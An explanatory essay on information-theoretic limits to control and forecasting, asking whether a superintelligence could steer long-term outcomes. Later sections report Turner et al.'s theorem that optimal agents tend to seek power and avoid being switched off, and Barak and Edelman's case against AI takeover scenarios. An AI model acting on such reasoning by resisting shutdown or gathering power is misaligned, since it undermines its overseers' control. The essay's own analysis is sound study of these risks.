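A glance that shows only whether the ball is in the left four boxes or the right four provides one bit and leaves two bits of uncertainty. A sensor that sometimes errs provides less information than a reliable one. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a sensor misreads it 10 per cent of the time. A reading reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, so it provides 0.53 bits. A sensor that is wrong half the time provides no information, but one that is always wrong provides a full bit, because an agent that knows about the fault can reverse every reading.

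Thinking about an observation cannot increase its mutual information with the state of the world. A superintelligence might extract everything the observation reveals, where a human would miss most of it, but it would then need another observation to learn more about that state.

### The most that feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what an agent gains by looking before it acts. Let ΔH be the amount by which an action reduces the system's entropy. Then

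ΔH (with feedback) ≤ ΔH (best one-shot action) + I(X;C).

Each bit that the agent observes can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best one-shot action could remove.

Suppose the agent can turn the coin over or leave it alone. If it acts without looking, the coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails, so the entropy stays at one bit. If it looks first, it can make the coin show heads every time, so by observing one bit it removes one bit of entropy. With the faulty sensor, the coin ends up heads 90 per cent of the time. This leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the agent has removed 0.53 bits, as many as it observed. An agent with a device that always turns the coin to heads wouldn't need to look.

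The proof takes four steps.

1. Before it looks, the agent's uncertainty is H(X). After it looks, its uncertainty is on average H(X) − I(X;C).
2. It is now in the same position as a one-shot agent that knew this much from the beginning. Its action can therefore remove no more than the best one-shot action could.
3. So the agent's remaining uncertainty is on average at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH (best one-shot action).
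4. Somebody who doesn't know what the agent saw is at least as uncertain about the final state as the agent is. The system's entropy therefore cannot be lower than this amount, which is what the theorem states.

The theorem applies to both linear and nonlinear systems. It assumes a fixed set of actions, one observation followed by one action and, in its simplest form, a finite number of states. According to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), a similar limit on physical entropy holds when a controller observes and acts repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions.

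Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the "best one-shot action" as the one that achieves the largest entropy reduction from any starting distribution, not necessarily the actual one. Suppose a hall has ten lamps, each on or off at random, and two buttons. One button turns off every lamp, the other does nothing, and the agent may press only one. The lamps and the unknown wiring together have an entropy of 11 bits. Pressing a button at random removes five of these bits, but an agent that has learned which button works removes ten, so observing one bit lets it remove five more. The theorem still holds because an agent that knew the wiring from the start could remove ten bits without observing anything.

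In a chaotic system, every available action may leave the motion chaotic. Uncertainty then grows whatever the agent does, so the best one-shot reduction is negative, and the agent must observe some bits just to stop the growth. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, the model insect population, with about 10,000 simulated trajectories for each of four targets. At the most chaotic target, the Lyapunov exponent was 0.55 per step, or 0.79 bits. The theorem implies that the controlled population must vary over an interval at least 1.73 times as wide as the smallest difference the sensor can detect. In the simulations, the interval was always somewhat wider than the minimum. Part of the gap probably arises because deviations at this target grow 1.93-fold per step, faster than the map's average rate.

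### Low entropy and good outcomes

An agent that always turns the coin to tails reduces its entropy just as much as one that always turns it to heads. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy. A comment on John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. An official who fights the rubbish with mixed success leaves the state of the streets uncertain, so he does worse by the standard of low entropy than an official who does nothing, under whom the streets are certain to be filthy.

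A reply to the comment suggests defining an artificial variable that contains more random coin flips the worse the outcome is, so that reducing the variable's entropy means improving the outcome. The mathematics then works, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are worse.

Many goals also don't require low entropy. A thermostat leaves the motion of the air molecules as uncertain as before, and a card dealer wants the order of the pack to be as uncertain as possible. It is more useful to ask how far observation can raise the probability of G, the agent's chosen set of outcomes. For an agent that observes b bits in total,

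P(G, with b bits observed) ≤ 2ᵇ × P(G, best attempt without observing).

Each bit an agent observes can at most double its chance of success, because an agent that can't see could guess what it would have seen and act on the guess. It guesses all b bits correctly with a probability of 1 in 2ᵇ, and then it does as well as the agent that looked. A burglar who has one try at a safe with a million combinations needs about 20 bits to be sure of opening it. Most observations help much less than this limit allows, because most of what an agent could look at has nothing to do with its goal.

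### A steady flow of observations

An agent that wants to stay in control has to keep acting, so engineers have asked how many bits it must receive at every step. The simplest case is a linear system with one variable:

next state = a × (present state) + push + disturbance.

If a is greater than 1, deviations grow and the system is unstable. With several variables, a becomes a matrix (a table of numbers). Its eigenvalues, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, are roughly the factors by which deviations in different directions multiply at each step. A direction is unstable if its μ has a magnitude above 1.

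The data-rate theorem states that a controller can keep such a system within bounds only if it receives more than

Σ log₂ |μᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum includes only the unstable directions. If deviations double in one direction, grow by half in another and shrink in a third, the controller needs more than 1 + 0.58 + 0 = 1.58 bits per step. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), researchers first proved the result for a single variable, where receiving more than this minimum is also sufficient, and then extended it to several.

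To see where the number comes from, suppose the state is a point on a line, and the agent's uncertainty about it grows fourfold at every step. Since log₂ 4 is 2, the agent loses two bits of knowledge per step. If it starts with 40 bits, it knows the point's position to within about a trillionth of the line's length. Without any observations, its uncertainty after t steps is

4ᵗ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2^(2t − 40)

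of the line. This reaches 1, the whole line, after 20 steps.

Now take an agent that begins with no idea where the point is but observes three bits at every step. Three bits are enough to show which eighth of the uncertain interval contains the point. The agent then pushes so that the middle of that eighth will land on the target. Meanwhile the eighth grows fourfold, so the new interval is half as wide as the old one. If small disturbances also widen it by 0.001 of the line at each step, the width W changes according to

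W → 4 × W/8 + 0.001 = W/2 + 0.001.

The width settles at 0.002 and stays there as long as the agent keeps observing and pushing. The theorem requires more than two bits per step because, with exactly two, the fourfold growth would cancel the fourfold gain in precision and the disturbances would slowly accumulate.

The table shows how long different agents take to lose track of the point completely.

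| Known at the start | Observed at each step | Without disturbances | With disturbances of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Nothing | 20 steps | 6 steps |
| 80 bits | Nothing | 40 steps | 6 steps |
| 40 bits | 1 bit | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| Nothing | 3 bits | Never: uncertainty shrinks towards zero | Never: uncertainty settles at 0.002 |

Going from 40 bits of initial knowledge to 80 means measuring the point's starting position a trillion times more precisely. This gains 20 steps in an undisturbed world but nothing in a slightly disturbed one, because the errors from the disturbances soon exceed the original measurement error. But receiving three bits per step is enough to keep steering indefinitely. An agent that keeps acting is therefore limited by the rate at which it receives information, and its initial knowledge soon stops mattering. Heninger and Johnson's point about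 better measurement applies only to that initial knowledge.

The necessary flow of information can be tiny. The spacecraft ISEE-3's deviations from its orbit doubled about every 16 days, so keeping it near that orbit required at least roughly 23 bits a year, less than a short text message contains. But each additional unstable direction adds to the requirement. A system with a million unstable directions, with deviations doubling daily in each, would require more than a million bits a day, and nobody has counted the unstable directions of an economy. In Lorenz's idealised turbulence, smaller eddies turn over ever faster, so controlling every eddy would require an unlimited flow of information. An agent that cares only about the largest eddies can try to treat the small ones as disturbances.

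The usual theorem assumes that the controller knows the system's rule exactly, can push as hard as necessary in every unstable direction, and receives its bits without errors. If the link is noisy, the controller must also be able to become increasingly certain of old messages, because the consequences of misreading them keep growing. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces the ordinary data rate with a stricter measure for this case. For nonlinear systems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same sum gives the minimum data rate for holding the system at a single point, with the eigenvalues taken from a linear approximation there. Keeping the system within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are mathematically different problems from holding it at a point.

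*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that an agent must also observe more when it doesn't know the exact rule by which the state changes. If the agent on the line knows only that deviations grow by a factor between 3 and 5, a deviation of exactly 0.1 could become anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so the agent is uncertain about the next state even when it knows the present one perfectly.

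### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some people think no agent can control more than it can predict. Part of the support for this view comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, especially the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, under which only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose a disturbance moves a pointer to one of nine positions, and a regulator can turn it back by one of three amounts. The regulator can at best confine the pointer to three positions. In general, if the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, then with D possible disturbances and R possible responses there are at least D/R outcomes. Here the regulator sees the disturbance before it responds, so it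 needs a wide enough range of responses but no forecast.

A later result seems to give prediction a role again. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator and a system whose states jointly determine an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. If its responses to one state led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome was already more common. If they led to the same outcome, varying them would add needless complexity.

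The proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are fixed and that the regulator can respond to the state itself. It also assumes that the state and response together determine the outcome, though *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes this last assumption. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that satisfies the theorem a "model" of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

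Wentworth objects that this is not what people normally mean by a model, since a device that copied its input to its output would qualify, and so would one that did the same thing whatever happened. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system, which leaves out the problem a model is supposed to solve.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the original theorem doesn't establish what its title claims. They prove a different theorem for systems that change by fixed rules in discrete steps. If an agent and its environment can stay within a set of acceptable states forever, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment, which it updates as it senses things. But the observer partly chooses these beliefs, and they may be trivial. This is how Virgo and colleagues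 explain the simple robots in artificial-life research that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Wentworth's own repair gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a courier can study a city map in the morning but learns his destination only at noon, when the map is gone. If remembering takes effort, he should memorize only what some possible destination might require. Similarly, the regulator receives information in two stages, must make the best possible decisions, and must store as little as it can in between. The later information also determines which of many tasks it faces, and these tasks are varied enough that any difference in what it ought to believe would matter to at least one of them. Such a regulator has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it saw in the first stage. Real agents satisfy these conditions only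 approximately, but an agent with many possible uses for its knowledge comes closer than a thermostat does.

None of these theorems requires a forecast of the distant future, but Conant and Ashby show why a little anticipation helps. A centre in a cow's brain raises its heat production, but only after its blood has cooled. Nerves in its skin detect a cold wind a few minutes sooner, so the cow can start producing heat before its blood temperature falls. Regulation that waits for an error can never remove the error entirely, so Conant and Ashby regard it as primitive.

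### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth also conjectured that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimisation. He measured optimisation by giving an agent a random goal and counting how many bits about the goal somebody could work out from the result.

The conjecture is false. Suppose an agent can write a million-bit message into the world, but only if it also enters a 50-bit password. If it has to guess the password, it achieves about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the password's 50 bits raises this to a million. Even with a one-bit password, observing that bit roughly doubles the average, from about half a million bits to a million.

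This is compatible with the rule that each observed bit at most doubles an agent's chance of success. Learning the password multiplies the chance of opening the lock by 2⁵⁰, however much the lock protects. The number of bits an agent observes limits how much more likely it can make an outcome, but not how large or valuable that outcome is.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a later LessWrong post, examines what else the agent needs. It models the world as a long string of bits that changes by reversible rules, as the microscopic laws of physics do. It finds no fixed limit on how much optimization one observed bit can unlock, but the world must already contain something that works like a lock, and the agent must know how that lock works. A commenter gives the example of an online game, where somebody who steals a rich player's password but knows nothing about the game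 can do very little with the account.

The relevant rules, written out in full, take more bits than the optimisation they make possible. But the laws of nature are so regular that a short description covers an enormous number of cases, which is why a little knowledge of chemistry can be enough to feed or destroy a city. The post also works out what happens if the agent doesn't know some of the rules. The unknown rules keep scrambling bits the agent was relying on, and the number it can still rely on falls exponentially with time. The agent would then have to keep observing to find out what had changed.

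### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a more direct connection between competence and knowledge. The theorem applies to an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, including goals with many stages, and succeeds at each nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals have more stages and the agent gets more reliable.

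Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to pull it a hundred times, and to indicate by its first move whether it is aiming for more than k openings or for k or fewer. A competent agent aims for more than k when k is 50 and for k or fewer when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability from its choices, whether or not the agent stores that number anywhere.

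The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state. The real world meets none of these conditions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The original theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, which may choose well without revealing any such probabilities.

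The meaning of "world model" is "surprisingly ambiguous", according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which notes that people can view even a plain rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues recover something more specific, a list of what each action is likely to do next. The theorem requires the agent to have only this single-step knowledge, even though its goals may be distant. An agent with a perfect list for Heninger's pinball table still couldn't forecast the ball's position beyond a dozen or so bounces, because it wouldn't know the ball's exact starting position.

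### What a controller has to predict

In one sense, an agent can never control an outcome more reliably than it can predict it. An agent that brings about an outcome G 95 per cent of the time, and knows how reliable it is, can predict G with 95 per cent confidence. But it can make this forecast because it is in control. The forecast doesn't include the path to G, or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

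The limiting argument depends on the premise that an agent can plan for a distant outcome only if it can forecast what its actions will lead to. This is true if a forecast as coarse as "somehow or other, G" counts. But if the forecast must have the long-range detail that chaos rules out, the agent on the line is a counterexample, because it can hold the point near its target for a million steps even though it could forecast no more than a few steps if it didn't intervene.

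That agent still has to know something about the future, namely roughly how fast deviations grow and how far a push of a given strength will move the point by the next step. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it turns on the heating when the room is warm, receives as much information as one wired correctly, yet the room overheats. The bounds on information don't account for this mistake, because they cover only how much an agent observes and not whether it responds sensibly.

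The agent's knowledge of what its actions do may be built in, as it is in a working thermostat, or the agent may learn it by experiment. If the agent on the line didn't know whether its pushes went left or right, it could usually find out from one push in the wrong direction, provided the point was still close enough to bring back. Either way, the agent only needs to know what its actions will do up to its next effective correction.

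The agent's model also has to stay accurate. Conant and Ashby pointed out that if the statistics of a system change slowly, the regulator's model must change with them. The Moon's pull on a spacecraft will be the same next year, but a persuasive message may stop working once enough people have heard it. An agent that steers people therefore has to use some of its observations to relearn what its actions do.

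## When can short forecasts do the work of long ones?

Corrections usually take resources, and late ones tend to take more. A coastal town that learns twenty years ahead that the sea will rise can add a little to its wall every summer. With only a month's notice, it would have to hire every contractor in the region. So even an agent that can keep making corrections forever may want to see far ahead, so that it can make them early.

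Planners often assume they need long forecasts. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, recalled that some colleagues found their month-ahead forecasts no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, argue that people confuse being uncertain about the distant future with needing to predict it. In nine years, an event that is now ten years away will be only one year away, and a planner who can still adjust then may need only a one-year forecast. The two economists built a mathematical model to find out when short forecasts are enough.

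### Keeping up with a changing market

The agent in the model keeps adjusting to conditions it does not control. In one of Millner and Heyen's interpretations, the agent is a firm that must decide how much to produce while the market price changes.

1. The firm's owner starts with last period's output, X₀, and chooses a new output, X.
2. She pays (α/2)(X − X₀)² for the change, where α measures how costly it is to adjust.
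3. She learns θ, the output that would have been best in this period, and loses ½(X − θ)².
4. She receives new forecasts of θ for every future period and updates her beliefs.

She aims to minimize the total of these losses. She discounts the future, so a loss one period later counts β times as much, where β is slightly less than 1.

The cost depends on the square of the change, so raising output by 10 units at once costs 50α, while doing it in ten steps of 1 costs only 5α. Millner and Heyen explain that a firm can make small changes with overtime and slightly larger orders, but a large change requires new workers, machines and suppliers. Early warning is valuable to the owner because it lets her spread a change over many periods.

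The precision of a forecast is 1 divided by the variance of its error. In the model, it depends only on the lead time, which is how many periods ahead the forecast is made. When the owner combines a forecast with her existing belief, their precisions add. If her belief about θ three periods from now has a precision of 1, and she receives a forecast with a precision of 3, her new belief has a precision of 4, with three-quarters of the weight on the forecast. One period later, she receives another forecast of the same θ, which is now only two periods away.

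Her best choice is a weighted average of last period's output and the values of θ that she expects:

X = aX₀ + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

μ₀ is the θ the owner expects this period, μ₁ the one she expects next period, and so on. The weights add up to 1, and each b is aβ times the one before. The table gives the weights calculated from Millner and Heyen's formulas when β is 0.95. The last column shows how closely she would follow a random series of θs if she knew it all in advance.

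| Adjustment cost α | Weight on last period's output | On this period's θ | On next period's θ | On all later θs | Variance in θ that her output reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% | 6% | 13% | 3% |

An α of 3 is already a high cost, since the owner then ignores most of what happens in the market. Even so, 70 per cent of the weight she gives to expected conditions falls on this period and the next.

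### What a forecast is worth at each lead time

Suppose at first that the owner has no other forecasts. Millner and Heyen work out how much a little precision about events m periods ahead is worth to her, compared with the same amount of precision about events one period ahead. In the simplest case the ratio is

R(m) = β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × (1 − q^m)/(1 − q), where q = a²β.

The first factor shrinks with m because later benefits count for less. The second grows when φ is below 1, because the owner then starts out more uncertain about the distant future and has more to learn about it. The last factor also grows, because an earlier warning improves more of the decisions she makes before the event.

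With α at 3, β at 0.95 and φ at 0.9, a forecast ten periods ahead has a relative value of

0.63 × 2.58 × 1.46 ≈ 2.4.

By this measure, the long forecast is worth more than twice as much as the short one. When φ is below β, as it is here, extending the forecast further always increases its value.

The result changes once the owner also receives short forecasts. A forecast ten periods ahead improves ten decisions, but not equally. With α at 3, 68 per cent of the forecast's value comes from the decision she makes in the period of the event itself. A perfect forecast one period ahead would remove that part of the value, and perfect forecasts one, two and three periods ahead would together remove 97 per cent of the total. These percentages follow from Millner and Heyen's formula for the owner's expected losses and don't depend on how uncertain the distant future is. With α at 8, the three short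 forecasts would still remove 88 per cent.

Real short forecasts are imperfect, so Millner and Heyen also imagine that the owner has a fixed total of precision to divide among the lead times. They use the fixed total only to compare benefits, because in practice precision is harder to achieve at some lead times than at others. In a draft of the paper, Millner and Heyen (2018) set β at 0.95 and made the total equal to the precision of the owner's initial belief about the current period. The owner then put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even with φ at 0.9. She put very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment costs were very large.

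According to the published abstract, short-run predictability "can be much more important" than long-run predictability, even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large. The online appendix covers an exception, in which the owner's initial belief about the present is fifty times as precise as all the forecasts put together. The short forecasts are then too weak to replace the long ones, and she puts more of her precision into longer lead times. Millner and Heyen call this case unrealistic, and it probably is for most firms. But nobody can predict an earthquake a week ahead, so a city writing a building code has to rely on the odds over the next fifty years.

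They also argue that their cost formula favours long forecasts because it makes sudden changes so expensive. That is true compared with a cost proportional to the size of the change, but some costs are the same whether a change is large or small. A firm that pays a fixed price to move its factory abroad needs to know whether the conditions that make the move attractive will last, so a forecast for next year is not enough.

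### Adapting to a future and steering one

The factory owner never affects the market price. Millner and Heyen point this out, and say that their model suits a small country adapting to climate change but not the whole world deciding how much carbon dioxide to emit. The world's emissions change the climate it will later have to adapt to. They also accumulate, so if a planner waits until a short forecast shows dangerous warming, much of the carbon dioxide causing it will already be in the air.

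In the model, the values of θ in different periods are also independent of one another, so knowing next year's value doesn't help the owner predict the following year's. Millner and Heyen needed this assumption to value each lead time separately, because otherwise a forecast for one period would carry information about all the others. Real conditions usually persist or build on one another. This can help someone who has only short forecasts, since next year's price is some guide to later prices, but it can also hurt them, as when a disease spreads unnoticed until it is too widespread to contain.

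The owner's losses also depend only on how far her output is from the best one, so a given gap causes the same loss in good times and bad. She can never go bankrupt, whereas an agent that could be ruined by one bad period would want earlier warning of that period than of others. Millner and Heyen did not study how much earlier.

Gwern cites the paper in his reply to Heninger, and it supports part of his case. Any agent with a distant aim will have to cope with many conditions it does not control, and the model shows that the agent can often do so with short forecasts, even when adjusting is expensive. But the owner in the model cannot move the price, so the model is not evidence that an agent could bring about a price of its choosing. Gwern has to rely for that on the results about feedback control, in which the agent's actions change the state of the system. Those results are also closer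 to pinball, since the player changes the ball's motion by hitting it.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

In *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Millner advises planners to remember that "you can always adjust". That is good advice for a government setting a payroll tax, but it doesn't fit the article's example of a farmer. She cannot change crops if the weather turns bad two months after planting, so she needs a forecast for the whole season when she plants.

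An agent that launches a probe it can neither steer nor recall is in the same position as the farmer, except that the flight may last centuries instead of a season. The agent can't correct errors in its aim after launch, so they grow for the whole flight.

Such an agent may still be able to choose when to commit. Suppose the owner of an ancient forest can fell it and sell the timber for 50. The standing forest is worth 90 if its plants contain a useful drug and nothing otherwise, with equal chances. In ten years, a survey will show whether they do.

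- If she fells the forest now, she gets 50.
- If she decides now to keep it for good, she gets 45 on average.
- If she waits for the survey, she keeps the forest when there is a drug and sells the timber when there isn't. On average she gets ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 = 70.

Someone who compared only felling with keeping would fell the forest and lose the chance of something better. Felling at once is the right choice only if waiting loses the owner more than 29 per cent of the value. In 1974 Arrow and fellow economist Anthony Fisher showed quite generally that when an act destroys something irreplaceable and better information is on its way, a planner who ignores that information will act too readily, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

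Waiting is valuable only if new information could change the decision. If the timber were worth 95, the owner would sell it whatever the survey found, so she might as well sell today. A superintelligence might have less reason to wait than a human, because it might work out the plants' chemistry from a few leaves. But if the missing fact is about the future, such as what people will want in fifty years, it may have to wait as long as anyone else.

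Delay can also forfeit the chance to act. Suppose a comet is leaving the solar system for good, and an agent has one probe that could reach it. If the agent launches today, the probe has a 60 per cent chance of arriving. After another year of tracking the comet, the agent could aim well enough for a 95 per cent chance, but there is an even chance that the comet will be out of range by then. Waiting therefore succeeds with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 per cent, and the agent should launch now. In general, it should wait only if

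S × (chance of success later) > chance of success now,

where S is the probability that the opportunity will still exist. For the comet, S would have to be above 63 per cent.

The agent can sometimes avoid this choice by changing the act. If it gives the probe a camera and a small engine, it can launch today and correct the course later, as NASA did with ISEE-3. The forest's owner could fell one corner and leave the rest. The limiting argument is strongest for acts that the agent can't undo, postpone or break into smaller steps. Nobody has estimated how many of the acts that would matter to a superintelligence are like that.

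### Money in the bank instead of a forecast

An agent can prepare for needs that it cannot yet identify. Suppose that in ten years it will need one of twenty tools, all equally likely and equally expensive, and that it can afford only one. If it buys a tool now, it has a 5 per cent chance of owning the right one. If it saves the money, it can buy the right tool once the need is clear. Saving means the agent doesn't have to forecast which tool it will need, which would take about 4.3 bits of information. It still has to predict that shops will sell the tool in ten years and that its money will have kept its value, but that is much easier than predicting which tool it will need.

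Resources also make late corrections easier. In Millner and Heyen's model, a firm with spare machines and trained staff has a lower α. When α falls from 3 to 1, periods beyond the next one drop from 30 to 14 per cent of the attention the owner gives to expected conditions.

Extra resources help less in a chaotic system, because the time an agent can wait between corrections grows only with the logarithm of its strength. If it becomes ten times as strong, it gains no more time than it would by measuring ten times more accurately, about three days for large-scale weather.

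*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the best-known formal argument that keeping options open serves most goals. The paper describes the world as a finite set of states, where each action has fixed odds of leading from one state to another. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent that starts there and acts perfectly would do on average over many possible goals.

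Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and will stay forever in the room it enters. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with three. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, its favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it will take the right door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with a suitable symmetry. Shuffling any goal's rewards among the states produces a set of variants. If one action leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus others, it will be at least as good as the other action for half or more of those variants. Being switched off is like entering the single room because it leaves the agent only one option, so for most goals the agent does better to stay on.

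In this theorem, an observer is uncertain about what the agent wants, but the agent knows its own goal and the odds of every outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't directly show that keeping options open can make up for poor foresight. But the same arithmetic applies to an agent that has one fixed aim and learns which of the four rooms serves it only after choosing a door. The door on the right gives that agent a 75 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent for the other door, provided the agent can recognise the room it needs.

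Critics have questioned how much follows from the theorem. Turner has since warned against applying results about perfect agents to the neural networks people actually train. The count of options also depends on how we describe the world. If partitions divided the single room into three, both doors would lead to the same number of rooms, even if nothing anyone cares about had changed.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave it more choices later and towards choices that leave less to chance, but would have no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. His result fits the example of the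 tools. Saving money helps an agent that will need to buy something, but that need depends on what the agent wants.

Keeping options open has drawbacks. Stockpiles decay, and gathering resources takes time that an agent could spend on its aim. Other planners may be competing for the same resources. Some opportunities are open only to those who commit. For example, a supplier will not build a factory to serve a customer who refuses to sign a long contract, so that customer may never get the parts it needs.

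Eventually the agent also has to use what it has saved, and then it needs a forecast that covers the time from the decision to the result. That may be a few hours if it buys a tool on the morning of the job, but it is still the whole flight if it launches a probe that it cannot steer.

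## Does greater intelligence still give an advantage over long horizons?

Humans can often make do with short forecasts too. If nobody can predict far ahead and nobody needs to, a superintelligence may have less of an advantage over people in long-term affairs than in chess. Barak and Edelman (2022) argue for roughly this conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

They expect AI to surpass humans at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that somebody will build an AI that can carry out plans lasting years. They doubt only that it would be much better than people at long-term strategy. They are arguing against the "loss of control" scenario, in which an AI with long-term goals of its own overpowers humanity. Such an AI would have to beat the humans of its time, who would also have powerful AI tools.

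Barak and Edelman call these tools "short-term AI", because people can judge their work soon after it is done. An engineer can test a bridge design before anybody builds the bridge, and an investor knows next week whether this week's trades made money. But nobody can judge with much confidence whether a strategy will raise a country's GDP over a generation until the country has tried it.

Barak and Edelman's main premise is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. The horizon formula shows why this is plausible for forecasts. Suppose errors double every day, a human's starting error is a hundredth of the largest error the task allows, and an AI's is a ten-thousandth. The human's forecasts fail after about seven days and the AI's after about thirteen. Both do well on day two, only the AI does well on day ten, and neither does well on day twenty.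 Extra skill therefore helps most at intermediate horizons. Barak and Edelman call this range a "Goldilocks zone", a phrase from Tetlock's advice to forecasters.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI in its decisions. In one, an AI adviser simulates a decision's effects and explains its recommendation in terms that people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human makes the decision and can soon see whether market share has grown.

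An AI chief executive instead chooses a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company keeps following it. Chess programs play this way when they sacrifice a queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and replies could explain. Barak and Edelman think business is too unpredictable for such trees to help much. They also doubt that a board would follow an AI blindly.

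Barak and Edelman consider one other possibility, an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling" for good decisions, and find no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning. But they leave out an AI that runs a company as most people do, by making a decision, looking at the results and adjusting. This AI would need no elaborate plan, and it could explain each step to the board. Its advantage would come from making many short-term decisions better than a human would, and they already expect AI to be good at those. Their argument is therefore much weaker against an AI that steers with feedback than against one that relies on a single elaborate plan.

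### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on raw intelligence, citing data that Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues collected on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The table gives earnings and average cognitive test scores for several occupations, with scores in standard deviations above the mean for all men.

| Occupation | Cognitive score above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
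|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman regard the work of chief executives and politicians as having the longest horizons. They argue that if this work depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would have intelligence scores in the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the heads of even the largest firms score far below that, and lower than doctors, who earn a third as much.

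But this expects too much of the scores, because a leader also needs other qualities. Suppose firms choose the best man in every thousand by adding up n independent traits, all equally important, and that intelligence is one of them. The average intelligence of the chosen men would then be

3.37/√n

standard deviations above the mean, where 3.37 is the average for the top thousandth when only one trait counts. With two traits, it falls to 2.4. With sixteen it is 0.84, almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. So the Swedish scores are compatible with intelligence being as useful to a chief executive as each of fifteen other qualities. They are also compatible with its being less useful than some of those qualities, or with luck deciding many appointments.

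Comparing occupations also doesn't show how much better a firm would do under a more intelligent leader. Medical schools select students by their school results, so doctors' high scores partly reflect how people enter the profession. Among the chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm. We would expect the opposite if intelligence became less useful as decisions affected more people over longer periods, but large firms may attract abler candidates because they pay more.

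Barak and Edelman consider the objection that firms might do better with more intelligent leaders than they now hire. They think this is unlikely, since firms pay their leaders so much that they would already have found such people. But firms can choose only among humans, so we can't infer anything from these salaries about a candidate whose intelligence is far outside the human range.

AI Impacts adds that if chief executives need charisma, and charismatic people aren't always the most intelligent, this trade-off alone could explain the data. It also corrects the premise about diminishing returns. Over long horizons, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but the best possible performance is still hard to reach, because it is hard to find good rules of thumb and to know when to apply them. AI Impacts concludes that the argument implies a smaller gap between humans and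 a superintelligence than one might expect, but doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

In replies to critics, Edelman agrees that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He says good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find, which is a major source of his uncertainty. But even if greater intelligence would make chief executives better, he says, short-term AI might give human executives the same improvement. This is a better argument than the one from test scores because it can hold even if intelligence is useful to a leader, as long as the leader can get it from a tool that does what the leader wants.

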